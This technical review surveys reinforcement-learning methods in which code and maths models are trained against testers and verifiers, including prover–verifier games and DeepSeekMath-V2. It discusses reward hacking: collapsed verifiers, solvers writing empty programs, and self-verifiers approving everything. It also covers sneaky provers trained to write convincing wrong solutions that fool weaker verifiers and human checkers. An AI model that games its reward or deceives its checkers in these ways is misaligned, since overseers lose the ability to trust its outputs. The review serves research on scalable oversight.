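Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, trained a single model to test programs that it could read and had written itself. Its tests became more useful, which suggests that shared weights and visible code do not by themselves produce trivial tests. However, the coder's reward depended only on the dataset's tests, so the model could not increase it by generating weak tests. The result therefore leaves open what happens when a model earns reward by passing its own tests.

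Their method, Test Cases Scaling (TCS), avoids Code-A1's weighted sum by training the tester in two stages:

- In stage 1, a test earns 1 if the reference solution produces the predicted output, and 0 otherwise. A test copied from the problem statement earns nothing.
- In stage 2, the test must also make a particular wrong program fail. The tester sees that program, which comes from the model's own recent attempts.

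A correct but easy test therefore earns full reward in stage 1 and nothing in stage 2. The stages are necessary because a weak tester almost never meets both conditions at once. When Xu and colleagues started with the stage 2 reward, the tester earned close to nothing for many steps and had little to learn from. They switched stages when about 75% of the generated tests were correct, which took 200 of 450 steps for the 1.5B DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen model and 40 of 200 for the 7B version.

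Code-A1 measures what stage 2 adds by selecting among 16 programs from the 7B model on TACO, a collection of competitive programming problems. Adding generated tests to a single test from the dataset raised accuracy by 0.9 points after stage 1 alone and by 3.1 points after both stages. One-shot accuracy was almost the same in both cases, so the difference came from better tests.

Xu and colleagues also compared joint training with training on only one role. These are the 1.5B model's results on TACO, in percent:

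| Training | One attempt | Best of 16, chosen by the model's own tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.63 | 5.78 |
| Programs only | 11.16 | 11.92 |
| Tests only | 7.85 | 15.35 |
| Both | 12.31 | 20.52 |

Training only on programs doubled one-shot accuracy but left the tests nearly useless for selecting among programs. Training only on tests made selection far more effective and also improved the code a little. Joint training was best on both measures, with the same number of steps as the programs-only run. When Xu and colleagues used the tests-only model's tests to select among the jointly trained model's programs, accuracy was 18.79%, 1.7 points lower than with the joint model's own tests. They think a stronger coder makes subtler mistakes for the tester to learn from.

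The experiments are missing an obvious comparison, in which the programs-only model writes the code and the tests-only model tests it. The results support training both skills, but without this comparison they don't show whether one model should have both.

### UTRL: an opponent that changes the reward

Adversarial testers existed before Code-A1. *ATGen* (2025) trained one on questions paired with faulty programs, with GPT-4o-mini supplying new faulty programs. *Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025) presents UTRL, which trains separate coder and tester models, as Code-A1 does, but gives the tester only the problem statement. Training alternates between long phases for each model, starting with the tester.

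UTRL's tester receives a weighted sum of two rewards. The discrimination reward is the share of the coder's sampled programs that fail at least one valid test. If a suite has three valid tests and four of six programs fail at least one of them, this reward is 0.667. The validity reward is the number of valid tests divided by the size of the suite, or by a set minimum if the suite is smaller. Without the minimum, a suite with one trivial test would receive the full validity reward. The coder's reward is the share of valid tests that its program passes.

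In Code-A1, the tester earns more when five tests expose the same bug in one program than when one test exposes it and the program passes the other four. In UTRL, one test is enough to catch a program, so the tester gains more by using its other tests to catch different programs.

Lee and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B, one as the coder and one as the tester, on 15,249 TACO problems. The coder solved 15.3% of 945 evaluation problems at the first attempt, compared with 15.9% for a coder trained on the dataset's tests. When GPT-4o wrote the training tests, accuracy stayed below 12%. To evaluate the tester, they used its tests to choose among 32 programs written by Qwen3-8B. The chosen programs were correct 14.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% using tests from the untrained tester, 13.3% using tests from GPT-4.1 and 20.3% using the dataset's tests.

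UTRL needs no tests for training, but as Liang and colleagues point out, it still depends on a reference solution. Like Code-A1 and TCS, it checks generated tests against this known correct program, which gives the right output for any valid input the tester proposes. A fixed suite covers only inputs chosen in advance. The reference also complicates the comparison with CURE, which trained without one. When both methods started from the same 7B model and a similar set of problems, UTRL's tests selected correct programs 14.1% of the time and CURE's 9.7%. ACE's adversary needs no expected outputs, but even ACE keeps a program for training only if it passes enough of the dataset's tests, which have known answers.

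UTRL also shows why the level of an adversarial reward is a poor measure of progress. The tester's discrimination reward levelled off at 0.626 in the first iteration. Lee and colleagues then trained the coder, and the same tester's reward dropped to 0.375 because the programs had fewer faults to find. Training the tester again raised its reward to 0.447. Although this was lower than in the first iteration, the tester was now better at selecting correct programs. A third iteration did not notably improve the reward, and Lee and colleagues suggest that a larger tester might improve for longer.

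## Helpful prover, sneaky prover and verifier: the prover–verifier game

Code-A1 and UTRL can run a program to find out whether it fails a test. A written solution to a mathematics problem is harder to check. An answer key shows whether the final number is right, but not whether a reader could follow the steps or spot a mistake in them. The prover–verifier game adds a reward for solutions that are easier to check, based on a verifier model's judgment. The prover, a strong model, writes a solution, and the verifier, usually a weaker model, scores how likely it is to be correct. The prover gets a higher reward for convincing solutions, so the designers also have to avoid rewarding convincing mistakes.

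### Why the verifier should commit first

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game for yes-or-no questions, using small neural networks. The verifier is rewarded for answering correctly, and the prover is rewarded when the verifier says yes, whatever the truth. The prover therefore helps the verifier when the correct answer is yes and misleads it when the correct answer is no. Anil and colleagues wanted the verifier to be complete, meaning that some prover can convince it whenever the answer is yes, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince it when the answer is no.

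They studied the game's equilibria, where neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The usefulness of these equilibria depends on which player commits to a strategy first and when the players see the question. If the verifier commits first, before seeing the question, every equilibrium is complete and sound. The verifier chooses a rule for checking messages based on how the prover will respond, and the prover then faces that fixed rule.

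If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send uninformative messages. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" half the time, and the prover's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the verifier assigns to "yes". With informative messages, the verifier might assign "yes" a probability of 99% when it is correct and 1% when it is not, for an average loss of 2.31. With uninformative messages, the verifier can do no better than assign 50% every time, and the loss is 0.69. If both players commit at the same time, the useful protocols are still equilibria, but so is one where the verifier ignores the prover.

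In one experiment, the verifier had to identify the colour of a plus sign in an image but could look at only the part the prover pointed to. Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and trained the prover further to fool it. The verifier still rejected false claims, whereas one trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted all of them.

However, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) showed in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that the link between equilibrium and a valid protocol can fail once the restrictions on the players' strategies are relaxed. They restored it with a game in which the verifier can question the prover over several turns and both players' losses depend on the verifier's worst errors rather than its average error. They also trained GPT-4o provers and GPT-4o-mini verifiers to check Python programs, some with a deliberately added bug. The two best protocols, both with several turns,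 improved accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone, although this training did not directly minimise the worst-case loss.

### One prover with two roles

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the game to language models from the GPT-4 family. In the main run, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The problems were grade-school mathematics questions with known answers from the GSM8K dataset, plus 100,000 synthetic ones.

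One model plays both prover roles under different prompts. In the helpful role it should solve the problem correctly, and in the sneaky role it should write a plausible solution with a wrong answer. The reward depends on the role, so the same solution can earn a positive reward in one role and a negative one in the other.

Each round has two phases:

- The verifier trains on right and wrong solutions to the same problem and learns to score the right ones higher. The solutions come from the original prover and, in later rounds, from the provers of earlier rounds too.
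- The prover then trains in both roles against the finished verifier.

Both models restart from their original weights each round, and only the verifier's training data changes. Each new verifier therefore learns from the tricks that fooled earlier ones. Kirchner and colleagues used half the problems to train the verifier and the other half to train the prover, so the verifier could not score the prover's work by recalling answers from its training.

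### Rewarding convincing solutions

The main reward depends on how a solution's verifier score compares with the average score of the solutions sampled for the same problem and role. If the score is above average, the reward is the difference when the solution's correctness fits the role, and the negative of the difference when it does not. Every other solution gets −1. An alternative, the gated reward, equals the verifier's score when correctness fits the role and −2 when it does not.

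The next table gives invented scores for four solutions to one problem. Their average is zero.

| Solution | Verifier's score | Main reward, helpful | Main reward, sneaky | Gated reward, helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and convincing | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Wrong but fairly convincing | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Right but hard to follow | −0.5 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −1.5 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

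In the helpful role, the main reward can rank a fairly convincing wrong solution above a correct one that is hard to follow. This violates a condition of the theorem that Kirchner and colleagues proved for their game, which requires any solution that fits the role to earn more than any solution that does not. The gated reward meets this condition but worked less well.

They suspect that the gated reward made the two roles settle on different styles. With that reward, a very small classifier could tell helpful and sneaky solutions apart throughout training. Since most sneaky solutions were wrong, a verifier could predict correctness from style without checking the mathematics. Under the main reward, the classifier separated the roles almost perfectly by the end of the first round but did little better than chance in the last round.

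### How hard the verifier was to fool

Kirchner and colleagues tested the verifiers by training new provers only to fool them, using three rewards, and counting the training steps each attack needed. Verifiers from later rounds generally took more steps to fool. After the first round, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute resisted every attack for the full 8,000 steps allowed. One with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4. Longer or different attacks might still succeed.

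The method worked only within a range of verifier sizes. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetitive text. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, and the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

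Later studies that did not train the models also suggest that a verifier needs some competence of its own. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a frozen verifier's verdicts fell to nearly chance on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended wrong answers to graduate-level science questions, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted them in 6.1% of runs, or 9.1% when the prompt also told the prover that its verifier was a smaller model. A prover trained to deceive might succeed more often than a prompted one.

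### Whether people could check the solutions

The verifier stands in for a person with limited time, so Kirchner and colleagues also tested people. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper, and collected 15,983 judgements. They left out problems on which a prover's sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect, about a third of the total in each round, so the results are less informative about very easy and very hard problems.

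Training the prover only for correctness made its solutions longer and eventually almost unintelligible, even when the answers were right. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on these highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. In the prover–verifier game, people instead judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on, and by the end they did about as well as on solutions from the original model.

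The effect of correctness training on legibility may depend on the model. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) compared reinforcement learning on checked answers with supervised training on GSM8K, and found that the legibility of the reasoning differed clearly between the two for Llama and Gemma models but barely for Qwen.

The sneaky prover's mistakes became more subtle. In one late example, two flatmates share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution's only error is giving 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. As a result, it rounds up to four gallons instead of three and charges each flatmate $100 instead of $75.

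The paper's abstract also reports that people became worse at judging sneaky solutions as the models' training progressed. This comes from a pilot study with ten people, who saw the training rounds in order over a month. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that learning or fatigue may have affected the result, so it is much weaker evidence than the main study of the helpful prover.

### The legibility tax

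The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a prover trained only for correctness. OpenAI reported that it improved on the original model by half as much as the correctness-trained prover did. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives final accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the correctness-trained one. This loss is called the legibility tax. If the final task is to answer correctly, rewarding the prover for convincing a weaker model lowered success by about 20 percentage points.

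Several parts of the design could be responsible, and the experiments do not separate their effects. The prover's text had to serve as both its working and its explanation, and Kirchner and colleagues suggest that separating the two might reduce the tax. The main reward can also favour a wrong solution over a right one, as in the table. Sharing weights with the sneaky role may have hurt too, since the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round.

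The size of the tax also depends on which provers are compared. Kirchner and colleagues could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the prover was less accurate but easier to follow. They did not measure how many correct answers a prover and a human checker would deliver together. The more legible prover could do better on that measure if people caught more of its mistakes.

### Solving first, explaining afterwards

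In their decoupled game, Kim and Lee use one model to solve the problem and another to present the solution to the verifier. They trained the solver, based on Llama-2-7b-chat, only for correct answers and then froze it. A translator built on the same base model rewrites the solver's working for a verifier based on Qwen2-1.5B. In the faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer, even if that answer is wrong. In the sneaky role, it must give a wrong answer, and its prompt includes the correct answer so that it can avoid it.

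The trainer samples four translations at a time and standardises their verifier scores to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. A translation gets a reward of −2 if it breaks its role or its score is not above average. Otherwise, its reward is its standardised score. The sign of that reward is reversed when a faithful translation repeats a wrong answer from the solver.

The flipped sign penalises the translator for making the solver's mistakes convincing, but the penalty is too small to make it prefer unconvincing translations. Among four samples, a standardised score can't exceed about 1.73, so even the most convincing translation of a wrong answer earns no less than about −1.73, which is still more than the −2 for a below-average one. The updates therefore make the least convincing versions less likely.

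### The theorem and its assumptions

Kim and Lee proved that when the verifier commits first, every equilibrium has three properties: the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer, the verifier accepts all of the faithful translator's correct solutions, and the verifier rejects every possible wrong solution. Conversely, any faithful translator and verifier with these properties form an equilibrium with some sneaky translator.

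A perfect verifier would have zero loss, so the verifier at equilibrium must also have zero loss. If a wrong solution could get a score above zero, the sneaky translator would switch to it and the verifier's loss would rise. If the faithful translator changed the solver's answer, it could earn more by keeping that answer. The solver may still be wrong, but then the verifier rejects the translation.

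The theorem assumes that the translators can write any text and always find their best response, and that a perfect verifier is available, none of which real training guarantees. Assuming a perfect verifier also weakens the conclusion. A solution counts as correct whenever its final answer matches the key, so a perfect verifier could solve each problem itself, compare the answers and ignore the explanation. The translator could then write nonsense followed by the solver's answer, and the game would still be at equilibrium. The theorem therefore links equilibrium to faithfulness, but any improvement in legibility has to come from using a verifier too weak to solve the problems alone. Kirchner and colleagues' theorem has the same gap.

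### What the decoupled game achieved

Kim and Lee trained on 16,000 problems from an enlarged version of GSM8K, half for the verifier and half for the other models, and tested on another 1,024 problems.

| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Untrained Llama-2-7b-chat | 9.6 |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0 |
| The same solver with the faithful translator | 56.9 |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3 |

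The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the legibility tax almost disappeared. This was nearly guaranteed, because the translator's prompt contains the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. Comparing this result with the ordinary game's 22.3% may also exaggerate the benefit of decoupling. Kim and Lee note that the prover in the ordinary game could not reason before writing its proof, which could explain some of the loss.

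They described the improvement in legibility from samples and did not test whether people could check the translations more easily. In one sample, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translation correctly calculates 126 books for the second day and then gives the answer as 168. The sneaky translation follows the same steps but answers 126. Kim and Lee point out that the faithful version had become shorter, but it had also lost the addition, the one step that would show a reader why 168 is right.

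## Solver and verifier trained against an answer key: Tango and V1-PairRL

In the prover–verifier games for mathematics, the verifier gives each solution a single score, which does not show the prover which step was wrong. The verifier in *RL Tango* (Zha, Gao and colleagues, May 2025) judges every step, and its judgements become part of the solver's reward. The solver and the verifier are separate models.

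Developers usually train such a verifier on labels for individual steps, which take people a long time to write. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) describes a common substitute, which counts a step as correct if a model can still reach the right answer from it within a fixed number of attempts. Tango rewards the verifier for its overall verdict, which the trainer checks against an answer key, and uses neither kind of step label.

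### Tango's two rewards

The solver earns 1 if its final answer matches the key and 0 otherwise. The verifier then reads the solution, marks each of its K steps correct or incorrect, and gives an overall verdict. Each step marked correct earns the solver 1/K, and each step marked incorrect earns it −1/K. The trainer normalises the answer rewards and step rewards separately and combines them:

solver's advantage = (1 − α) × answer advantage + α × step advantage

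Each token's step advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for the current step and all later ones, so a token isn't penalised for earlier mistakes. With GRPO, α starts at 0.1 and shrinks to 0.001, which keeps the answer key dominant and limits the harm if the solver learns to exploit the verifier.

The verifier's reward is

verifier's reward = verdict score + 0.8 × format score

The verdict score is 1 if the verdict agrees with the key and 0 otherwise. The format score is at most 1 and drops if, for example, the verifier skips a step.

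Neither term depends on whether the step judgements are right. Those judgements can still improve, because the verifier writes them before its verdict and careful checking makes a correct verdict more likely. But a correct verdict can also follow poor checking. In one example from the paper, the solver had to count the integers n for which an expression containing log n is a real number. The correct answer is 901, and the verifier rightly rejected the solver's answer of 1000. However, the verifier objected to a harmless step because it confused n with log n, and its own count was 899. It still earned the full verdict score, so GRPO would reinforce the faulty reasoning along with the verdict. DeepSeekMath-V2, a later system, also scores the verifier's written criticisms.

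### When most solutions are wrong

Early in training, the solver gets most problems wrong, so a verifier can get a high reward by marking every solution wrong. Zha and colleagues found that ordinary GRPO quickly produced such a verifier.

Suppose only one of ten solutions is right. A verifier that labels every solution wrong gets nine verdicts right. A verifier that is 70% accurate on both right and wrong solutions gets only seven right on average, although it is far more useful.

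The same imbalance affects the updates. Suppose the verifier can't yet tell good solutions from bad ones, and out of five verdicts on any solution, it says "wrong" three times and "correct" twice. Leaving the format score aside, GRPO gives these advantages:

| | The one right solution | The nine wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Each "wrong" verdict | −0.82 | +0.82 |
| Each "correct" verdict | +1.22 | −1.22 |
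| Sum over all "wrong" verdicts | −2.4 | +22.0 |
| The same sum with Tango's weights | −2.4 | +7.3 |

The nine wrong solutions push the verifier towards "wrong" nine times as hard as the right one pushes it away. Tango multiplies each advantage by a weight inversely proportional to the square root of the number of solutions of the same kind, right or wrong. Here the weights are 1 for the right solution and 1/3 for each wrong one, so the ratio falls from nine to three. Dividing by the number of solutions instead of its square root would remove the remaining imbalance, but each update would then depend heavily on a few right solutions.

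The weights cannot help once the verifier gives the same verdict every time, because GRPO then has no differences between verdicts to learn from. Zha and colleagues also trained the verifier alone for 40 steps before the solver began learning from it.

A collapsed verifier can also distort the solver's behaviour. Suppose it marks every step as incorrect in two solutions, one with two steps and one with four. The step rewards are −1/2 and −1/4, so each solution's total is −1. Zha and colleagues divided by K to make these totals equal, so that the solver would have no reason to prefer more or fewer steps. But GRPO then subtracts the average over all six steps, −1/3, which leaves the short solution's steps with negative advantages and the long solution's with positive ones. Their first tokens get step advantages of −2.83 and +2.83, so the solver learns to write more steps. A verifier that marked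 everything correct would teach it to write fewer. The low value of α limits the damage in both cases.

### Checking Tango's solver and its step judgements

Zha and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the solver and Qwen2.5-7B as the verifier, and updated the verifier once for every three solver updates. After 200 updates, the solver averaged 46.1% accuracy on five competition-mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for a solver trained by GRPO alone and 25.8% before reinforcement learning. On four benchmarks outside mathematics, Tango scored 61.1% and GRPO scored 57.6%. The gains were similar with two other reinforcement learning algorithms.

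Tango's gains of about seven points each on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench are better evidence than the result the paper highlights, a doubling of accuracy on AIME 2025 from 10% to 20%. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the doubling amounts to three more correct answers, and the other two benchmarks are much larger. Tango also used more computation per solver update, because a second 7B model had to check every solution. But on MATH-500 it matched GRPO's final accuracy after 60 solver updates, or about 120 updates including the verifier's, compared with GRPO's 200.

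Zha and colleagues checked the step judgements independently with ProcessBench, a set of solutions with annotated errors. Its F1 score combines accuracy on faulty solutions with accuracy on correct ones, and a verifier that gives every solution the same verdict scores zero.

| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.5 | 36.6 | 29.7 | 27.4 | 32.6 |
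| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Tango's verifier | 53.1 | 48.2 | 37.8 | 36.3 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | 65.8 | 52.1 | 32.5 | 31.7 | 45.5 |

Tango's verifier had the best average among the models of 7 or 8 billion parameters because it did well on the two harder sets. On the easier sets, it was clearly worse than Skywork-PRM-7B, a model trained specifically to score steps. The results do not include the Qwen2.5-7B base model before it was trained as Tango's verifier, so they do not show exactly how much the training helped.

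A second check used a simple task with known step labels, joining the last letters of the words in a list. With 1.5B models, step judgements on unseen examples became more accurate during training, although the reward covered only the verdict and the format. However, a wrong letter almost always leads to a wrong final answer, so the verdict reward tracks the steps more closely here than in mathematics, where a solution can contain a bad step and still end with the right answer.

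The same task showed that an inaccurate verifier can be worse than none. When Zha and colleagues froze the verifier, the solver made no progress for the first 20 steps and ended up less accurate than one trained with GRPO alone.

### V1-PairRL: one model that compares its own programs

Tango's verifier helps the solver through the reward. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced V1-PairRL, which trains a single model in both roles but keeps the verifier's scores out of the solver's reward. If training the verifier improves the solver, it must do so through the shared weights.

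The verifier rates programs in pairs because models often give too many programs top marks when they rate them one at a time. On one coding problem, a model gave 12 of 16 programs a perfect 10, and the one it selected was too slow for large inputs. When it compared programs in pairs, it selected a faster, correct one.

In each training step, the model writes four programs per problem, and the trainer runs them on ground-truth tests. A program earns the solver 1 if it passes them all and 0 otherwise. The trainer then forms pairs from the same programs, and the model rates both programs in each pair from 1 to 10. Let v be a rating rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let y be 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. The verifier's reward is the average over the two programs of

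1 − |v − y| if |v − y| ≤ 0.2, and 0 otherwise

The threshold of 0.2 addresses the first of two collapses that Singh and colleagues describe. Without it, the verifier learned to rate every program near the middle of the scale. The next table shows the reward for a pair in which the first program is correct and the second is wrong.

| Rescaled ratings | Without the threshold | With the threshold |
|---|---|---|
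| 1.0 and 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1.0 and 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Singh and colleagues explain the collapse as a way to avoid being very wrong. On average, though, a middling rating never earns more than a confident one. If the verifier has no idea which program is correct, rating both programs 0.5 earns the same average reward as guessing. If it is 60% sure that a program is correct, a rating of 1 earns 0.6 on average and a rating of 0.5 earns 0.5. Early in training, however, the reward does little to discourage middling ratings.

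The threshold means that a rating of 0.5 earns no reward, but it does not encourage the verifier to express doubt accurately. A verifier that is 60% sure that a program is correct still does best by rating it 1, just as it would if it were certain. This matters because V1 treats a large gap between two ratings as a sign of confidence when it later selects among programs.

### The empty solution loop

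The second collapse, which Singh and colleagues call the empty solution loop, involves both roles. If the trainer includes pairs of wrong programs, the solver may start to write empty or obviously broken ones. These are easy to judge, so the verifier's reward rises while the solver gets worse.

The solver's own reward for correct programs does not always discourage empty ones. If all four programs for a problem fail, their advantages are zero, so an empty program is not penalized. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in reward checks, notes that groups with identical rewards are common even when the checker makes no mistakes. A solver that succeeds on one attempt in five will fail all four attempts 41% of the time. Even when another attempt succeeds, an empty program gets the same negative advantage as a program with one small bug.

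The verifier gets the maximum reward for rating two empty programs at zero. The trainer compares verifier rewards across different pairs, so it treats judgements of easy pairs as better than average and reinforces them.

As with a coder and tester that share weights, GRPO normally applies each role's reward only to that role's output, so the verifier's reward can affect the solver only through the shared weights. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (Chen and Pan, 2026) found a similar link in image generators, where one update changed both how a model made images and how it scored them. Shared weights explain how verifier updates could alter the solver, but not why they would make it write empty programs in particular. Singh and colleagues do not isolate the cause or report how often the loop occurred.

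To fix this, V1-PairRL trains the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct program. If all four programs fail, the verifier gets no reward from that problem. An empty program can therefore appear in a pair only when another program for the same problem is correct, and the solver's reward then always gives the empty program a negative advantage.

Because of this restriction, the verifier never trains on a pair of wrong programs, although it will often have to compare such pairs on hard problems. The restriction also makes at least half of the training programs correct, so giving every program the top score receives a reward of 0.5 on a mixed pair and 1.0 on a pair of correct programs. This class imbalance is milder than Tango's and runs in the opposite direction.

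In V1-PairRL, tests determine the solver's reward, so a lenient verifier doesn't increase it. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) examines training in which the model's own verdicts determine the solver's reward. The model can then increase its reward by approving more of its answers without improving them, and without safeguards its verifier tends to end up approving everything.

### What V1-PairRL gained

Singh and colleagues co-trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 as solver and verifier for 150 steps and compared it with the same model trained only to write programs. Each model had eight rollouts per problem, so the co-trained one wrote half as many programs. Its one-shot accuracy was still higher, by 2.9 points on LiveCodeBench v5, 2.7 on LiveCodeBench v6 and 8.7 on CodeContests.

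Answer length may explain part of this advantage. Training made the models' reasoning longer, and many answers hit the length limit, especially from the model trained only to write programs. Singh and colleagues let both models continue for up to 2,000 more tokens and, if the reasoning was unfinished, inserted a sentence telling the model to answer immediately.

The researchers also trained a version of V1-PairRL that rates one program at a time. When each model selected among 16 of its own programs, V1-PairRL scored 53.9% on LiveCodeBench v5 and the single-rating version scored 47.4%. V1-PairRL led by 7.3 points on CodeContests. But the two versions differ in selection method as well as training. Before this training, switching from single ratings to pairs raised the same base model's accuracy by 4.3 points on LiveCodeBench v5 and 6.7 on CodeContests. Most of V1-PairRL's advantage may therefore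 come from selecting by pairs rather than from the training.

Another experiment gives clearer support for co-training. Singh and colleagues trained the verifier on programs that the original model had written in advance, rather than on programs from the current model. Accuracy after pairwise selection was lower on all three benchmarks.

### Whether learning to verify improves solving

V1-PairRL trains solving and verifying together, so it does not show what each skill contributes to the other. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models for 1,000 steps on either solving or verifying alone. The models trained to solve earned reward for correct answers to mathematics problems, while those trained to verify earned it when their judgments of their own answers agreed with the answer key.

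Chen and colleagues balanced the verifier's data by putting equal numbers of right and wrong answers in each batch, whereas Tango adjusts the weights. They also left out problems on which every sampled answer was wrong.

The table gives average solving accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, and accuracy at judging another model's solutions, in percent.

| Model size | Solving: trained to solve | Solving: trained to verify | Judging: untrained | Judging: trained to solve | Judging: trained to verify |
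|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2 | 21.7 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3B | 28.5 | 29.5 | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7B | 38.9 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Models trained only to verify solved about as many problems as models trained to solve, with far fewer tokens. At 7B, their responses averaged 1,152 tokens, compared with 4,458 for models trained only to solve. Chen and colleagues suggest that verification training helps a model notice and fix mistakes as it works. To test this, they gave models partial solutions with errors inserted by GPT-4.1. The model trained to verify recovered from these errors more often than the model trained to solve.

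The comparison may make verification training look stronger than it is, because solving-only training sometimes improved accuracy only slightly. When the 1.5B model answered MATH-500 problems by majority vote, its accuracy was 52.2% before training, 54.2% after solving-only training and 55.2% after verification-only training.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the transfer from verifying to solving does not work in reverse. Their results at 1.5B and 3B support this, but at 7B, solving-only training raised judging accuracy by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points from verification training.

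They then combined the two kinds of training. Alternating between phases of solving and verifying gave average solving accuracies of 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3% for the three model sizes, between 0.9 and 2.5 points higher than solving-only training. Training both skills within each step, as V1-PairRL does, gave 21.1%, 28.5% and 37.2%, which was worse than solving-only training for the 7B model. All the models trained for the same number of steps, but verification required extra computation to generate and judge answers.

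## Proof writer, verifier and meta-verifier: DeepSeekMath-V2

Tango's trainer can compare a verdict with an answer key because its problems have final answers. Many theorems, such as "if n² is even, then n is even", have no final answer to compare. Even when a problem asks for a number, a solver can reach the right one through a faulty argument. A compiler can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but no such compiler exists for proofs in ordinary prose. Training a model to write prose proofs therefore requires a reward based on a judgment of the proof itself.

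Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to provide this reward and a meta-verifier to check the verifier's work. DeepSeek released the model in November 2025 with open weights. It has 685 billion parameters (Willison, *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-Math-V2*, 2025), about fifty times as many as CURE's largest model.

### A verifier that could invent faults

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems from the website Art of Problem Solving and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a generally sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a severe gap got 0.

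The verifier reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution. It lists the proof's faults and gives a score on the same scale. Its first reward was

verifier's reward = format × (1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|)

where the format term is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise.

An invented proof of the statement about n² lets n = 2k, calculates n² = 4k², and concludes that n is even whenever n² is even. The algebra is correct, but the argument proves the converse, so an expert would score it 0. If the verifier also scores it 0, but the only fault it lists is the false claim that 4k² is odd when k is odd, it still earns the full reward because the formula doesn't include the listed faults. Tango's verifier reward has the same weakness.

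Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, found that rewarding only the verdict could also ruin the verifier's writing. With two possible verdicts, a random one is right half the time, so training sometimes reinforced responses that repeated phrases or jumped to a conclusion. In the collapses they inspected, responses often degraded severely within 5 to 10 training steps of the first such signs. They added a language model that cancels the reward for malformed responses. It checks fluency, not mathematics, so it probably wouldn't catch the complaint about 4k².

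### Checking the listed faults

Shao and colleagues did want to check the mathematics. Experts scored a set of the verifier's analyses, and the team trained the meta-verifier to match those scores. An analysis gets 0 if all the faults it lists are unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. If every listed fault holds up, it gets 1, or 0.5 if it contains a misstatement or its score doesn't fit the faults it found. The verifier's new reward is

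verifier's reward = format × (1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|) × meta-verifier's score

The next table applies both rewards to the flawed proof about n², assuming that the meta-verifier follows its instructions correctly.

| Verifier's analysis | Verifier's score | Meta-verifier's score | First reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the proof shows only the converse | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
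| Says only that 4k² can be odd | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Makes both complaints | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Notices the converse but calls it a minor error | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Finds no faults | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under the first reward, GRPO would give the first three analyses the same advantage. The new reward separates them.

The last row shows a limit of the meta-verifier, which is instructed to accept an analysis that reports no faults, even if the proof is obviously wrong. It therefore catches faults that the verifier invents but not errors that the verifier misses, which only the expert's score penalises.

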